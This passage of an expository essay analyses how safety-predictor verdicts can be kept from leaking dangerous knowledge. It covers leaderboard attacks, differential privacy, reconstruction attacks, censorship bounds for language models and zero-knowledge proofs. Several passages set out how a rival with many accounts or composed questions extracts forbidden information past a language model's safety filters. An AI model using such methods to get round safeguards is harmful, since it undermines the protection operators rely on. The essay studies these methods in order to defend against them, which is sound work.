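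Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to stop such attacks. Competition hosts such as Kaggle had mainly limited how often contestants could submit and, to some extent, rounded the scores. *The Ladder* describes these measures as poorly understood heuristics. The Ladder mechanism shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

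The proof that this works counts transcripts. If η is 0.1 and scores run from 0 to 1, a contestant's score can improve only about 11 times. To describe the whole series, it is enough to list when each improvement came and what the new score was, since every other reply was a repeat. For t submissions, this takes at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits

For 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's limit is about 183 bits, while 1,000 ordinary scores rounded to one decimal could carry 3,459 bits. For a million submissions, the limit rises only to about 303 bits, so the possible error in the displayed score grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

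Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder mechanism with 4,000 hidden answers. The majority-vote attack badly distorted the ordinary leaderboard but had only a small effect on the Ladder. They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, and the rankings hardly changed.

For a safety predictor, a clear improvement could mean a design whose risk is at least five percentage points lower than the asker's previous lowest. A researcher making an agent safer would learn when she had made real progress. A rival looking for dangerous designs would learn very little using one account. Of the thousand designs, 989 are not dangerous, so his first submission would almost certainly get a risk near zero. His account would then keep getting that figure whatever he submitted. If the operator reported increases in risk instead, the mechanism would lead him towards the most dangerous designs.

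The drawback is that the researcher gets the same useless repeats when she moves on to an unrelated project, so she needs a new ladder for each one. But a rival could then claim that every design he submits is a new project.

Collusion has the same effect. Zheng extended the analysis to contestants with several accounts and found that the bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so 1,000 accounts make it ten times as large. If a contestant uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder gives no protection, because an account's first score is always new. A rival with 1,000 accounts would get an ordinary verdict on each of the thousand designs.

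Blum and Hardt mention a more cautious version that doesn't assume one account per person. It compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard, whoever achieved them. A predictor could similarly keep a shared record of the lowest risk so far, but an asker would then learn how much progress his competitors had made.

A shared ranking can also reveal too much if it is exact. Zheng describes an attacker who has two accounts and sees only their ranks. The attacker changes one predicted answer at a time, submitting from alternate accounts, and uses the ranks to tell whether each change was an improvement. This eventually lets the attacker get every answer right. A safe leaderboard therefore has to show some unequal entries as ties.

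### A limit on the whole series of releases

The Scientist AI's guardrail applies its threshold, α, to one answer at a time, comparing the risk of releasing it with the risk of staying silent. Suppose α allows any answer that raises the odds of harm by up to 10%. Fifty answers that each raise the odds by 10% would all pass, but together they would multiply the odds by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, turning a 0.1% risk into one of about 10%. The guardrail doesn't detect this increase because each comparison starts from the risk that earlier answers have already created, so by the fiftieth question staying silent is almost as risky as answering.

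In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A_safe. It limits how much the whole deployment may raise the log-odds of harm compared with a predictor that never answers. The comparison covers all releases to all askers, so splitting the questions between accounts doesn't avoid the limit.

The combined increase isn't always the sum of the separate ones. Two halves of a dangerous plan may each be harmless alone, so the second answer does nearly all the damage. A guardrail can catch this if its context includes the earlier questions, but it may release both halves if it evaluates each question separately. Other answers overlap, so the second adds almost nothing. Differential privacy has rules for combining the privacy losses from single answers, but nobody has worked out such rules for harm in general.

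With such a rule, an operator could divide A_safe among the releases. If the operator expects 1,000 answers and allows the whole series to at most double the odds of harm, and if the effects add in log-odds, each answer may raise the odds by only about 0.07%. Such a low limit could block many useful answers. The paper also suggests an online risk budget, which would subtract each answer's estimated effect from a running total. Harmless answers would then use almost none of the budget, leaving more for the others.

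Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, including whether to reset the budget after each episode. Resetting it for every new user would bring back the problem of multiple accounts.

The budget can also leak information, because an asker who can see when it runs out can tell how harmful the predictor rated his questions. Someone who gets only 12 answers has probably found a more dangerous line of research than someone who gets 500. The operator can prevent this by deducting the same amount for every question, but then the budget only limits the number of questions.

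## Noisy answers and differential privacy

An operator who counts each answer against a leakage budget needs a measure of leakage that adds up in a known way over many answers. Differential privacy provides one, but it requires the operator to add random noise to the answers.

### Telling the truth three times in four

The idea comes from surveys on embarrassing subjects. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed letting chance decide whether a respondent tells the truth, so that a "yes" proves nothing about the person who gave it. In his method, as Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues describe it in *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2013), people give the correct answer with probability 2/3 and the incorrect one with probability 1/3. Statisticians call this randomized response. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, gives a version with coins:

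1. Flip a coin. If it lands tails, answer truthfully.
2. If it lands heads, flip again, and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

A person says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 if their true answer is "yes", and with probability 1/4 if it is "no".

Differential privacy expresses this protection as a number, ε (epsilon). A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

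P(M(x) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in S)

where e is about 2.718. In a survey of one person, changing the true answer from "yes" to "no" changes the chance of hearing "yes" from 3/4 to 1/4. The ratio is 3, and the same is true for hearing "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. Warner's version has a ratio of 2 and an ε of about 0.69. By Bayes' rule, one reply from the coin version can multiply the odds of either answer by at most 3, whatever the asker believed before.

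Suppose the predictor gives its verdict on the thousand designs in this way and is correct three times in four. On average, it labels 8.25 of the 11 dangerous designs "dangerous", along with 247.25 of the other 989, for a total of about 256 warnings. Ten of these warnings go to designs that work, 7.5 to the ten that are dangerous and 2.5 to the ten that are safe. A warning therefore raises the chance that a design works from 2% to only 3.9%, whereas the exact verdict raised it to 91%.

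But the chance that the design is dangerous is now only 3.2%. A researcher who obeyed the warnings would give up 256 designs to avoid eight dangerous ones and would still miss about three. The reply "not dangerous" keeps more of its value, since it lowers the risk from 1.1% to 0.4%.

Less noise makes the warning more useful to everyone:

| Share of truthful replies | ε | Chance that a design works, after a warning | Chance that it is dangerous, after a warning |
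|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 48% | 52% |
| 100% | no limit | 91% | 100% |

The last two columns rise almost together. Noise makes the warning less accurate about danger, and the rival uses that same information as a clue, so no noise setting gives the researcher a good warning without also giving the rival a good clue.

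Warner's method works for surveys because nobody needs to know any one person's answer. The share of "yes" replies is 1/4 plus half the true share, so a statistician can calculate the true share from the replies. If the predictor gave noisy verdicts on a million designs, 11,000 of them dangerous, the estimate of the number of dangerous designs would typically be off by about 900. With a thousand designs, 11 of them dangerous, it would typically be off by about 27, which makes it useless.

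### Spending ε

If each answer gets fresh noise, the asker can average it out by repeating the question. When he submits a dangerous design 20 times, he typically hears "dangerous" 15 times and "not dangerous" five times. Each "dangerous" triples the odds of danger and each "not dangerous" divides them by three, so the ten extra "dangerous" answers multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds rise from 1:90 to more than 600:1, and the chance that the design works returns to 91%.

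The operator can store the first noisy reply and repeat it, as with random refusals, but a slightly altered design may still get fresh noise. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the privacy parameters of the answers. Answers with parameters ε₁, ε₂ and so on are together private with parameter ε₁ + ε₂ + …, and Ligett notes that this holds even if the asker chooses each question after seeing the earlier replies. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, call ε a privacy budget, which is divided among the steps of a task.

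Under the sum rule, called basic composition, the 20 replies above have a total ε of 22, which gives no practical protection. To keep 100 replies about a design from multiplying the odds of danger by more than 3, the operator must limit each reply to an ε of 0.011. The predictor would then give the true answer only 50.3% of the time. All askers must also share one budget, because collusion would defeat separate budgets, as it defeats the query limits that Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer discuss in *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018).

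A sharper rule, advanced composition, allows for the fact that noisy replies partly cancel. Suppose each of 1,000 replies has an ε of 0.01. Basic composition gives a total of 10, but the odds would move that far only if all 1,000 replies pointed the same way. Usually about half point each way, and the logarithm of the odds typically moves by about 0.3. The advanced rule ignores the extremely unlikely cases and lets the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of replies, k:

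total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

Here δ (delta) is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at one in a million, the total for the 1,000 replies is about 1.8 instead of 10. The advanced formula doesn't help with a few revealing replies, such as the 20 above, because it gives a larger total than simple addition.

δ has to be very small. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*, point out that if δ is one divided by the number of records, the definition permits a method that publishes one randomly chosen record every time. With a thousand designs, a δ of 0.001 would permit the operator to publish one blueprint in full.

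### Charging mainly for warnings

Most designs in the example are harmless, so it seems wasteful to charge the budget equally for every reply. The sparse vector technique charges mainly for replies that cross a threshold. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) gives its core in a few steps:

1. Add noise to the threshold once, and keep the result secret.
2. For each question, add fresh noise to the true answer and compare it with the noisy threshold.
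3. If the answer is below the threshold, reply "below" and go on to the next question.
4. If it is above, reply "above" and stop.

The operator can restart the procedure after each "above", up to a fixed number of times.

The "below" replies use little of the privacy budget because the threshold is noisy. Suppose one record changes and every true answer goes up by one. If the threshold were also one higher, all the "below" replies would be at least as likely as before, and the noise makes that higher threshold nearly as likely as the original. This shift covers every "below" reply, however many there are. It does not cover the "above" replies, so each of those uses up a separate share of the budget.

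The amount of data needed for a given accuracy then grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and the square root of the number of "above" replies. Going from 1,000 questions to a million doubles the data needed, and going from one "above" reply to 100 multiplies it by ten.

The technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six published versions, including their own, and found that four did not give the protection claimed for them. Two had no limit on the number of "above" replies, and one released the noisy answer along with the "above" reply. None of these three has a finite ε. The fourth used too little noise. In its intended application, with a limit of 50 to 400 "above" replies, the true ε was about 75 to 600 times the stated one. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a computer-checked proof for a version in which the questions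 don't depend on earlier replies.

For a safety predictor, the technique suits questions about large groups. One example is "Is the share of dangerous designs in this family above 5%?", asked about a family of 10,000. One design can change the true share by at most 0.01 percentage points. With an ε of 1 and one "above" answer permitted, the version by Lyu and colleagues adds noise that averages 0.04 percentage points to each answer, which hardly matters. If the question is about the risk of a single design, changing that design can move the answer from 0 to 100%, so the noise has to be 10,000 times larger, which makes the reply worthless.

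### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) states a general law that applies to every method of protection: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy in a spectacular way". This is a reason not to add just a little noise and hope it is enough, which an operator may prefer to do given how much noise a formal guarantee requires.

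Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim gave the first proof of this kind in 2003. Suppose a database holds a yes-or-no fact about each of n people, or n designs, and users can ask how many in a group have a "yes". Each answer may be off by at most E. An attacker with unlimited time asks about every possible group, then rules out every possible database that disagrees with at least one answer by more than E. The true database is among those that remain, and the attacker picks any one of them.

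The survivor can differ from the truth in at most 4E places. For the group of entries that are "yes" in the survivor and "no" in the truth, the true count is zero and the survivor's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to the entries that are "no" in the survivor and "yes" in the truth. If counts of working designs among the thousand were off by at most one, the attacker would get at most four designs wrong and find at least 16 of the 20 that work.

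Asking about every group is impossible in practice, since a thousand designs form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. But Dinur and Nissim also found a fast attack that rebuilds nearly the whole database if the noise is much smaller than the square root of the number of designs.

Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, tried a later version of this attack on Diffix, a commercial system from Aircloak, which had offered prizes for successful attacks. Diffix let analysts ask unlimited counting questions about confidential data and added random noise to each count. To stop analysts from averaging the noise away, Diffix derived it from the wording of the question and the data covered, added more noise for each extra condition, and banned many operations that could be used to reword the same question.

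Cohen and Nissim asked 3,500 different questions, each about a nearly random subset of 73 bank loans, and each answer came with noise of about 4. They then used a standard optimization method to find the set of loan statuses that best fitted all the answers. It got every loan right, both in this group and in three larger ones of up to 142 loans. The company later said it had introduced fixes. According to Cohen and Nissim, fear of similar attacks was a large part of why the US Census Bureau chose differential privacy for its 2020 census.

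A safety operator who adds some noise to counts or risk estimates but allows unlimited questions should expect the same result. This can happen even if no single answer is revealing and there are no repeated questions to catch.

### One record or a general fact

The main obstacle to using differential privacy for safety verdicts is that it is designed to hide the contribution of one record while revealing conclusions that don't depend on that record. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a smoker more, but in their view the study hasn't leaked his information, because it would have reached the same conclusion without him.

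"Agents with this kind of memory can carry out long plans" is a conclusion of the same sort. If the predictor learned it from thousands of papers and programs, removing any one of them would not change the conclusion. A predictor could therefore be trained with strong differential privacy and still reveal exactly which designs work. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that, given enough data and computing time, almost anything that can be learned can be learned with differential privacy. This makes differential privacy useful for medical research, but it also means that it hides very little from a rival who wants general principles.

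Differential privacy can still protect the people who supply the data. If laboratories submit confidential designs, an operator could publish statistics about them without exposing any one laboratory's work. This protection weakens when the records are related, because the privacy parameter ε for a group of k records is k times that for one. If 50 designs share a trick and all work or all fail together, an ε of 0.1 for each design becomes 5 for the trick, and the published statistics can change a reader's odds that the trick works by a factor of up to 148.

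The noisy verdict at the start of this section avoided the problem by treating the danger of a single design as the whole record. This hid capability but also made the warning useless.

### Naming the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a framework, Pufferfish privacy, in which the designer states what to protect. It needs three things:

- a list of possible secrets, such as "this design works";
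- pairs of secrets that the asker must not be able to tell apart, such as "this design works" and "this design does not work";
- a set of prior beliefs, written θ (theta), that askers might hold.

A format then satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every reply, every pair and every θ in the set,

P(reply | works, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(reply | does not work, θ)

and the same is true with the two secrets swapped. This means that no reply can multiply or divide the odds of the secret by more than e^ε.

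The secret can be a general fact, which differential privacy would not protect. The choice of pairs also permits partial disclosure. Kifer and Machanavajjhala describe a rule that lets people learn that Bob is ill but not whether he has cancer or AIDS. An operator could similarly reveal that a design works but not which of ten memory methods makes it work.

With the totals for the thousand designs as the prior, the plain verdict has an ε of ln 490, or 6.2. The verdict that is true three times in four has an ε of 0.69, because a working design gets a warning about twice as often as one that doesn't work.

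Naming the secret also makes better formats possible. Suppose the predictor warns about all 11 dangerous designs and adds decoys, false warnings for 489 of the 979 harmless duds, which it picks at random:

| Reply | Designs | Designs that work | Dangerous designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 500 | 10 | 11 |
| No warning | 500 | 10 | 0 |

The chance that a design works is 2% after either reply, so ε is zero and the reckless rival learns nothing. The careful researcher still benefits, because a design without a warning is never dangerous and has a 2% chance of being both safe and useful, compared with 1% for a design labeled "not dangerous" under the plain verdict. The decoys fall only on duds, so she loses nothing from them.

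This seems too good to be true, and it depends on two conditions.

The first is that the asker believes what the operator assumed. Suppose a rival already knows that his own design is certain to be dangerous if it works. If he gets no warning, he knows that the design doesn't work, and a warning doubles the odds that it does. The operator could add this rival's beliefs to the set, but then the decoy format would no longer qualify. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that if the set contains every possible belief, a format must give nearly the same replies whatever the data are to qualify, which makes it useless. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call assumptions about the data fragile because an asker's private knowledge can invalidate them. The noisy verdict is sturdier because one reply can't change the odds that a design works by more than a factor of 3, whatever the asker believes about the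 link between danger and capability.

The second condition is that the predictor picks its decoys only once, as with random refusals. Otherwise, repeated questions would expose the working designs.

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, show that this can happen with privacy definitions of this kind in general. They construct methods that leak nothing when run once but can reveal an entire database when run twice. Protecting more secrets or adding similar prior beliefs does not reliably prevent this leakage. They also prove that Pufferfish methods must satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy if their leakage is to add up like an ordinary budget and stay within it after any further processing. To build such methods, they start from a differentially private method and convert its ε into a Pufferfish ε. In the example, this again gives something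 like the noisy verdict.

In *Statistical Privacy* (2025), Breutigam and Reischuk found that one answer to a counting question can need less noise if the asker is assumed to be less informed. They leave repeated questions to later work.

### A limit on forbidden knowledge

Glukhov and colleagues carry these ideas over to language models. Their inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question, and they measure only the confidence he gains in forbidden answers. For one such answer a, the impermissible information leakage, as Glukhov and colleagues define it, is

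P(a | replies) × log₂(P(a | replies) / P(a))

Multiplying by the final probability makes a rise from 10% to 90% count a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although the ratio is the same in both cases. If the forbidden answer is "this design works", the plain verdict "dangerous" leaks 5.0 bits. The average leak over both replies is 0.045 bits, which is less than the mutual information of 0.056 bits because the latter also includes what the asker learns about designs that don't work.

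A system meets their censorship bound if the average leakage stays below a chosen limit, L, even when the worst-case asker in an assumed set asks the k questions that leak the most. Because the bound limits only the average, it can permit rare replies that reveal a great deal, a weakness it shares with mutual information.

For example, the mechanism they propose to meet the bound returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise a safe string, such as an empty reply. It chooses between them at random, regardless of the answer, so an empty reply reveals nothing. The operator sets t to L divided by the largest average leakage an unprotected answer could have. If L is 0.01 bits and the worst asker has the 2% prior, t is 0.01/0.045, or 22%. The predictor then answers about one question in five, and its usefulness also falls to 22%. But any answer that gets through is exact, so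 a rival who asks about all thousand designs still gets two or three real warnings, each with a 91% chance of pointing to a working design.

For a series of k questions, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage is at most k × L plus a further term for dependence between the replies. That term can account for all the leakage. Suppose designs A and B each have an independent 50% chance of working, and the forbidden question is whether A works. Neither "Do A and B have the same outcome?" nor "Does B work?" reveals anything about A on its own, but the two replies together reveal whether A works. The extra term is zero if the forbidden answer determines the replies, or if the replies are independent of one another once that answer is known. A predictor whose answers bear on many connected facts will rarely meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the asker writes all the questions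 in advance.

Even where the extra term is zero, the predictor could answer only about one question in 450 if the total for 100 questions is to stay at 0.01 bits. Leakage is a real concern, since an experiment by Glukhov and colleagues found that dangerous knowledge can leak from a language model through replies that its safety filters allow.

### When the limit on usefulness binds

Their last theorem covers every mechanism that meets the censorship bound. Let U be what an honest asker wants to know, F the forbidden fact and Y the reply. Learning about U alone can't convey more than learning about U and F together, so

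I(U; Y) ≤ I(F; Y) + I(U; Y | F) ≤ I(F; Y) + H(U | F)

H(U | F) is the uncertainty about the useful fact that would remain for someone who already knew the forbidden one. Splitting I(F; Y) into its forbidden part, which is at most L, and its permitted part gives the theorem:

useful information ≤ L + H(U | F) + permitted information about F

With a yes-or-no secret, the last term helps little. If L is zero, the asker's belief in the forbidden answer never changes, so he can't become more confident in the permitted answer either.

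H(U | F) then depends on how much the useful and forbidden facts overlap. It is zero if they are the same fact, as with the toxicity of a molecule.

For the thousand designs, the overlap is only partial. The exact verdict carries 0.087 bits about danger. Someone who already knew which designs work would still lack 0.031 of those bits, so a format that leaks nothing about capability can convey at most 36% of the verdict's information. The theorem does not guarantee that any format reaches this limit. The decoy format conveys 0.011 bits, about a third of what the theorem allows, although it lets the careful researcher avoid every dangerous design.

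These figures are small mainly because most of the designs are duds, and there is little to learn about a dud. Half of the working designs are dangerous, so if a design is known to work, the verdict gives a full bit of information about danger and leaks nothing about whether the design works. The limit is therefore tightest for untested blueprints. Once a developer has demonstrated a running agent, an operator can give that developer the exact verdict without revealing that the design works, as long as no rival sees the reply.

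## Proving a verdict without showing the design

The formats described so far require the asker to trust the answer. A government that reads "not dangerous" about a company's agent can't tell whether the company consulted the predictor, or whether it submitted the design it intends to build. The company could publish the design so that the government can check, but then every rival would have it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

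### A small proof with square roots

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) describes one that uses square roots. Here is a simpler variant with small numbers.

Alice, the prover, claims to know a square root of 23 modulo 77, meaning a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her secret is 10, because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. Anyone could find this root by trial and error, but the task becomes extremely hard if 77 is replaced by the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each. She convinces Bob, the verifier, as follows:

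1. Alice picks a random number, say 6, and sends Bob the remainder of its square, 36.
2. Bob flips a coin.
3. If it lands heads, Alice reveals the 6, and Bob checks that its square is 36.
4. If it lands tails, she reveals 6 × 10 = 60, and Bob checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder. Both leave 58.

They repeat this with a new random number each time.

A proof of this kind needs three properties. The first is completeness, which means an honest prover succeeds. Alice can always answer because she knows both the 6 and the 10.

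Soundness means that a false claim almost always fails. Anyone able to answer both questions could divide 60 by 6 and get the root, so an impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both. She fails each round half the time, so her chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

The third property, zero knowledge, means that Bob learns only that the claim is true. Cryptographers prove this by showing that Bob could have simulated the whole conversation himself. He flips the coin first. For heads, he picks a random number and squares it. For tails, he picks the final answer, say 60, and works backwards to the first message that fits it, which is 36. These invented conversations have exactly the same probabilities as real ones, so Bob learns nothing about the root from a real one that he couldn't have found alone. Simulatable refusals pass the same test, because the person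 asking could have generated them alone.

Bob is still convinced by the real conversation, because Alice had to send the 36 before he flipped the coin. Nobody else has reason to believe his record of it, since he could have made it up. Marleau and colleagues see this as a drawback for arms control, where both governments may want to convince third parties.

### Comparing warheads

Arms inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. One approach is an information barrier, a machine that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. But the machine holds secret data, so the host country worries that the data will leak, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the machine.

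Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain their protocol with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to prove that they hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both of its buckets. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held equal numbers, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from each bag.

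Their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaces the marbles with neutrons. Inspectors first need a template, a warhead they already accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through an object onto a set of detectors, and the pattern of counts would normally reveal the object's structure. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the template's pattern.

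Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and the template lets 600 of them through. The host preloads that detector with 400. A matching warhead adds 600, for a total of 1,000. Every other detector also ends at 1,000, apart from random noise, as if the beam had met no object. The inspector could have predicted this result, so she learns nothing about the design from it.

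A cheating host could bring a fake warhead along with detectors preloaded to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object. With one template and one fake, she has a one-in-two chance of catching him in each test, and repeating the test makes him less likely to go undetected.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on hidden arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Neutrons left visible bubbles in their detector tubes, so the tubes needed no electronics that either side could tamper with. An identical arrangement gave the expected flat result. Three of four altered arrangements gave clearly different results. The fourth, in which an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that chance alone would produce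 1.3% of the time.

A "no match" result can reveal a great deal, whereas a "match" reveals almost nothing. If an object lets 750 neutrons through, the detector ends at 1,150 instead of the 1,000 expected for a match, so the inspector learns that the object blocks 150 fewer neutrons than the template at that spot. If she also knows what the object is, she can calculate the template's count. For example, an empty box lets all 1,000 neutrons through, for a total of 1,400, so she can work out that the preload is 400 and that the template lets 600 through. Comparisons between agent designs had the same weakness when the asker knew one of the designs.

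A host who cheats risks this leak, which may deter him. But Marleau and colleagues point out that an honest host risks it too. Slight errors in aligning the objects leave small traces that could add up over many tests, and inspectors will want to see the equipment reject a fake, which exposes the preload. One remedy they suggest is to pool the detectors before counting so that nobody can tell which position each count came from. They had not determined whether the remaining variation would still reveal something.

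They also found no way to do without the trusted template. If every object the host presents is an empty container, they all match.

A developer could use a similar comparison to show that the agent it is running is the one a regulator approved. For exact copies, comparing short digital fingerprints of the two files is enough. The template scheme doesn't cover the harder problem of proving that the design is safe in the first place, so someone else must do that.

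### The secret quantum circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a discovery that they considered too dangerous to publish in full. It concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography with an algorithm that Peter Shor devised in the 1990s. No such computer exists yet, and when one could be built depends partly on how large it has to be.

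Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two ways to run the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number in earlier estimates, could run the attack in minutes.

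They published these figures but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer. They argued that defenders need to know how close the danger is, because people who overestimate what an attack requires may put off replacing their cryptography. Defenders don't need the instructions, which would mainly help attackers. Software companies usually get a few months to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, but replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes far longer.

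An unsupported estimate would also have caused problems, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and a false alarm can damage them. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that Google consulted the US government before publishing, and they urge other research teams to use such proofs.

### What Google proved

The proof covers the most expensive part of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. For the smaller machine, it states that Google has a circuit with a particular fingerprint that uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates and adds points correctly in 9,024 tests. The attack needs 28 such additions, each with about 200,000 extra gates for looking up stored values:

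28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

This is within the published limit of 90 million.

The number of tests comes from the soundness requirement. Shor's algorithm still works if the circuit gets a few inputs wrong, so Google only had to show that it is right at least 99% of the time. A worse circuit would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

When no verifier is present to flip coins, as Bob did for Alice's proof, a standard method derives the test inputs from the circuit itself, so the prover can't pick easy ones. But a cheat could keep altering a bad circuit in private until one version happened to pass. To make this hopeless, the chance of a bad circuit passing must be far smaller than the one in a million in Alice's proof. The advantage is that anyone can check the finished proof, whereas only Bob could rely on Alice's.

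Google's researchers wrote an ordinary program that runs a circuit on the tests and counts its gates. They then used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly while hiding its input, which here was the circuit.

### A forged proof

In April, the security company Trail of Bits got the same system to accept a proof of an impossible circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the two bugs in the checking program that made this possible. The program didn't check that each instruction in the hidden circuit had a valid code number, and certain invalid numbers made it carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a circuit erase a qubit in a way that no real quantum circuit can.

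The forged proof passed Google's verification with a stated count of 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used about six million Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues corrected the program in a revised version of their paper. The bugs did not affect their actual circuits.

The failure was in the proof's soundness, so it allowed a false claim to pass but exposed nothing about the hidden circuits. Secrecy made the forgery harder to spot. A claim of zero gates is obviously suspicious, but if Trail of Bits had claimed two million, nobody could have checked that against the circuit. The company argues that zero-knowledge systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. It found the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation.

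### How the secret came out

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, published circuits with similar qubit and gate counts, along with the code to build them. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5% more qubits than Google's limits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The paper's figures are compared with Google's limits because Google's exact counts remain secret, as *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) notes.

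The hardest step in adding points is a multiplication that has to overwrite one of its inputs to save memory. Schrottenloher splits the calculation behind it in two. The first part runs Euclid's method for finding common divisors and records each step, and the second replays the record to produce the result. He took the idea from a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Google's own team had published that paper a few months before its announcement.

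Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulated him the same day. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers, and that he hadn't expected it to last the year. He now thinks researchers should publish such results openly, for three reasons:

- Announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred.
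- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. As a student, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he took them for homework.
- A proof identifies who has the secret, so criminals or governments know whom to threaten.

By September, participants in an open competition had designed circuits that needed fewer resources than Google's or Schrottenloher's. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports a circuit with 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates.

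Google's argument for withholding depends on how long the secret lasts. Two months of secrecy are worth little when the quantum computer is probably years away and Google's own deadline for replacing its cryptography is 2029. The proof gave defenders a credible estimate in March, but open publication would have done that too. Gidney's third objection applies even to a secret that lasts, because the pressure on its holders grows as the attack becomes practical.

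Trail of Bits adds that a proof can't replace eventual disclosure, since defenders also learn from the technical details. Setting a fixed date to publish the circuits would have addressed this objection, but not Gidney's.

### Separating the leaks

Nobody had to break the zero-knowledge proof to uncover the circuits. The useful information came from what Google had published alongside it and before it:

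| Source | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| The proof itself | That the statement is true |
| The wording of the statement | Limits on the costs, and the general type of circuit |
| The announcement | That a much cheaper attack exists, and who has it |
| The team's earlier papers | The main technique for multiplication |

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that their wording revealed two facts about the method. The circuit does its arithmetic with classical reversible logic, and the attack handles the additions in batches, a technique called windowing. They considered both disclosures harmless because recent work on the problem had used the same techniques. Schrottenloher used the second fact to settle the overall structure of his attack, but he might have chosen the same structure anyway.

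The fingerprint could also leak information. Nobody can turn it back into a circuit, but anyone who guesses the exact file can confirm the guess. This is harmless for circuits because there are too many possibilities to guess from. But a fingerprint of a safety verdict would reveal the verdict, because an outsider could compute the fingerprints of "dangerous" and "not dangerous" and see which one matched. Cryptographers avoid this with a commitment, which mixes in a long random number before taking the fingerprint.

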